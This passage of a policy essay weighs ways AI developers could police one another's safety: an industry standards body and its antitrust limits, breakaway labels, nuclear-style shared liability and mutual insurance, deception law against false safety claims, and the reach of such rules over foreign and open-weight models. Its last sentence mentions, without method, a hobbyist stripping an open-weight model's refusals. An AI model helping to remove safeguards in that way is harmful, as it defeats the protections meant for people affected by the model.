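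The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers remained undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that a draft White House order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang opposed it. Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

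A voluntary body can expel only its own members. Membership rules were still undecided in September, and Wallstreetcn reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. At first, expulsion might therefore threaten only the three founders, which had the three highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's July index. A body with three members would also hesitate to expel one. An expelled company could keep selling its models and would suffer only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

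The Frontier Model Forum has the same weakness. It lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, according to an April 2026 article on the legal affairs site Lawfare. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes that Congress provide all three for a new body. A government agency would approve the body's rules, which would bind every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations.

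The body Thomas proposes would rarely need to expel a developer. For lighter offences, it could order extra testing or closer monitoring, and the supervising agency could impose large fines or suspend a model. Developers could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and then to a court. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, 12 to 10. Thomas expects companies to support enforcement against their rivals, because each rule burdens some of them more than others. He wants the independent majority because the same self-interest could lead companies to write rules that are easy for them to meet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, likewise argues that developers should not set the standards alone, since they have weakened earlier commitments.

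### Would antitrust law allow it?

Competitors that agree to shut another company out of a market may break antitrust law, even if they say the reason is safety. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a gas industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval after tests influenced by its competitors, and that utilities would not supply gas to heaters without the seal. The U.S. Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

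An AI standards body would run a similar risk if its members persuaded cloud companies not to host models it had not approved. The body would be easier to defend if it only withdrew its own label, applied published tests to everyone and let companies appeal. But a lax developer could more easily ignore this milder penalty.

Mills describes a bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026. It would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. The exemption might not help much when developers agree to expel a rival, which is very different from sharing a warning about hackers. Thomas would add a broader exception for safety work to the law that sets up his proposed body. Until Congress passes that law, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability.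 Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives developers more room to work together on safety than the debate implies.

### Leaving to found a stricter label

If a group will not expel a lax member, the careful members can leave. In the earlier example of five careful developers and one lax one, suppose the five start a new label that requires a care level of 0.8. If outsiders understand the new label, each of the five nets 0.48 instead of 0.38.

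The move is worthwhile only if the new label costs each of them less than 0.10. They would have to pay for inspections and for teaching customers what the label means. Without inspections, the lax developer could join them. Many of Germany's leading wine producers have a label of this kind through the VDP, an association whose members must meet stricter standards than German wine law requires.

The planned AI standards body partly resembles a breakaway label, since three of the four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum are setting it up and want it to have a more direct role in testing. A breakaway label also has a downside for the public. Companies that stay with the old label no longer face pressure from the careful members who left, and customers who never hear of the new label may go on trusting the old one.

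### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant regularly and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades but reveals them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about the operators in *Hostages of Each Other*.

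Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, also requires every operator to help pay for a serious accident at any operator's plant, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it runs.

Shared liability makes companies watch one another, but it also weakens each company's own reason to be careful. Suppose a serious AI accident costs $6 billion, and a lax developer could cut its yearly chance of one from 4 percent to 1 percent by spending $100 million a year. If it has to pay for its own accidents, the spending saves it $180 million a year on average, so it spends the money. If six developers share the cost of every accident equally, it saves only $30 million, so it doesn't. The other five would save $150 million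 between them, so they have a reason to make it spend the money. Sharing therefore helps only if they can see what the lax developer is doing and have some power over it.

INPO had both, but its warnings to the Philadelphia Electric Company about the Peach Bottom plant had little effect for years. In 1987, the government's nuclear regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been asleep in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives left within months. Peer pressure seems to have worked best once the regulator had stepped in.

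AI developers would find it harder to copy the arrangement. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they lost little by letting another operator's engineers see their plants. An AI developer would be showing its research to companies that want to overtake it. Professional inspectors who work for none of the developers could reduce this problem. But if they kept their grades secret, as INPO does, outsiders still couldn't tell which developers were safer, and the weakest would keep benefiting from the industry's good reputation.

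Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favors a law that would require leading developers to insure against catastrophes. The law he proposes would encourage a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. It would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up an insurer only for itself, because then no outsider would have money at stake. The earlier example supports him on this point, since the other five developers' losses create the reason to monitor. A mutual could also charge a lax member more, which would restore some of the incentive to be careful that sharing losses removes.

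### When a safety claim is deceptive

American law already forbids companies to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Companies must also have evidence for factual claims before making them.

Regulators have used such laws against AI companies, although the best-known cases concern products built for particular uses. In 2024, the commission accused Evolv Technologies of exaggerating how well its AI scanners detected weapons in schools. The settlement banned unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts. That year, Texas also settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its AI made fewer than one severe error per 100,000 outputs. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing.

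A free rider is harder to catch, because its signature on a pledge is genuine. A true statement can still be deceptive if it leaves a false impression, but someone would have to show that customers thought signing the White House accord meant, for example, that the company had finished an outside audit. Vague words such as "responsible" carry even less legal risk, because courts often treat them as mere boasting. Careful developers therefore take on more legal risk by publishing exact figures than lax ones do by publishing slogans.

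A pledge can be written so that breaking it counts as deception. Under the Safe Harbor agreement between the United States and the European Union, American companies publicly certified that they followed certain privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against those that didn't. In 2014, it settled with 12 companies, including three football teams, that claimed to be certified after their certificates had lapsed. Many of its Safe Harbor cases were of this kind. Proving that a company has no right to a label is much easier than proving that it hasn't been careful enough to deserve it.

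Competitors can also sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act, a US federal law. A careful AI developer would have a reason to sue if it could show that it had lost sales because a rival invented test results, and it would know better than most customers how to spot them.

### Foreign and open-weight developers

A country can apply a minimum standard to any company that sells there, wherever the company is based. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model until his proposed body had certified the version they use. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without a vote on them. He expects the ban to work better on businesses than on individuals, who can often get around a block.

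The threat of expulsion cannot deter a developer that never joined. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Elon Musk called for leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models, but doubts that Chinese companies would be easy to persuade. Thomas hopes that each country will eventually test its own companies' models and accept other countries' results. Governments would then have to trust one another's testers, which would also be a collective reputation problem.

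Open-weight developers have even less reason to cooperate, since they may earn nothing from the people who download their models. Thomas would require companies that deploy these models in the United States to use only those on a government register of models that had passed safety tests, and to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. This looks like the kind of rule that Laufer and colleagues warn about, because it binds the company downstream. It should be less likely to backfire if the government tests the original model, since a model released without safeguards would then be kept off the register.

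Shared liability could affect some of these developers indirectly. Thomas would fund his proposed body through a charge on companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to their customers, including those who run foreign and open-weight models. But the charge would be the same for safe and dangerous models, so it would fund oversight without rewarding developers for making safer models. Deception law could apply to an American company that advertises an open-weight model as safer than it is, but not to a hobbyist who downloads the same model, removes its refusals and runs it at home without telling anyone.
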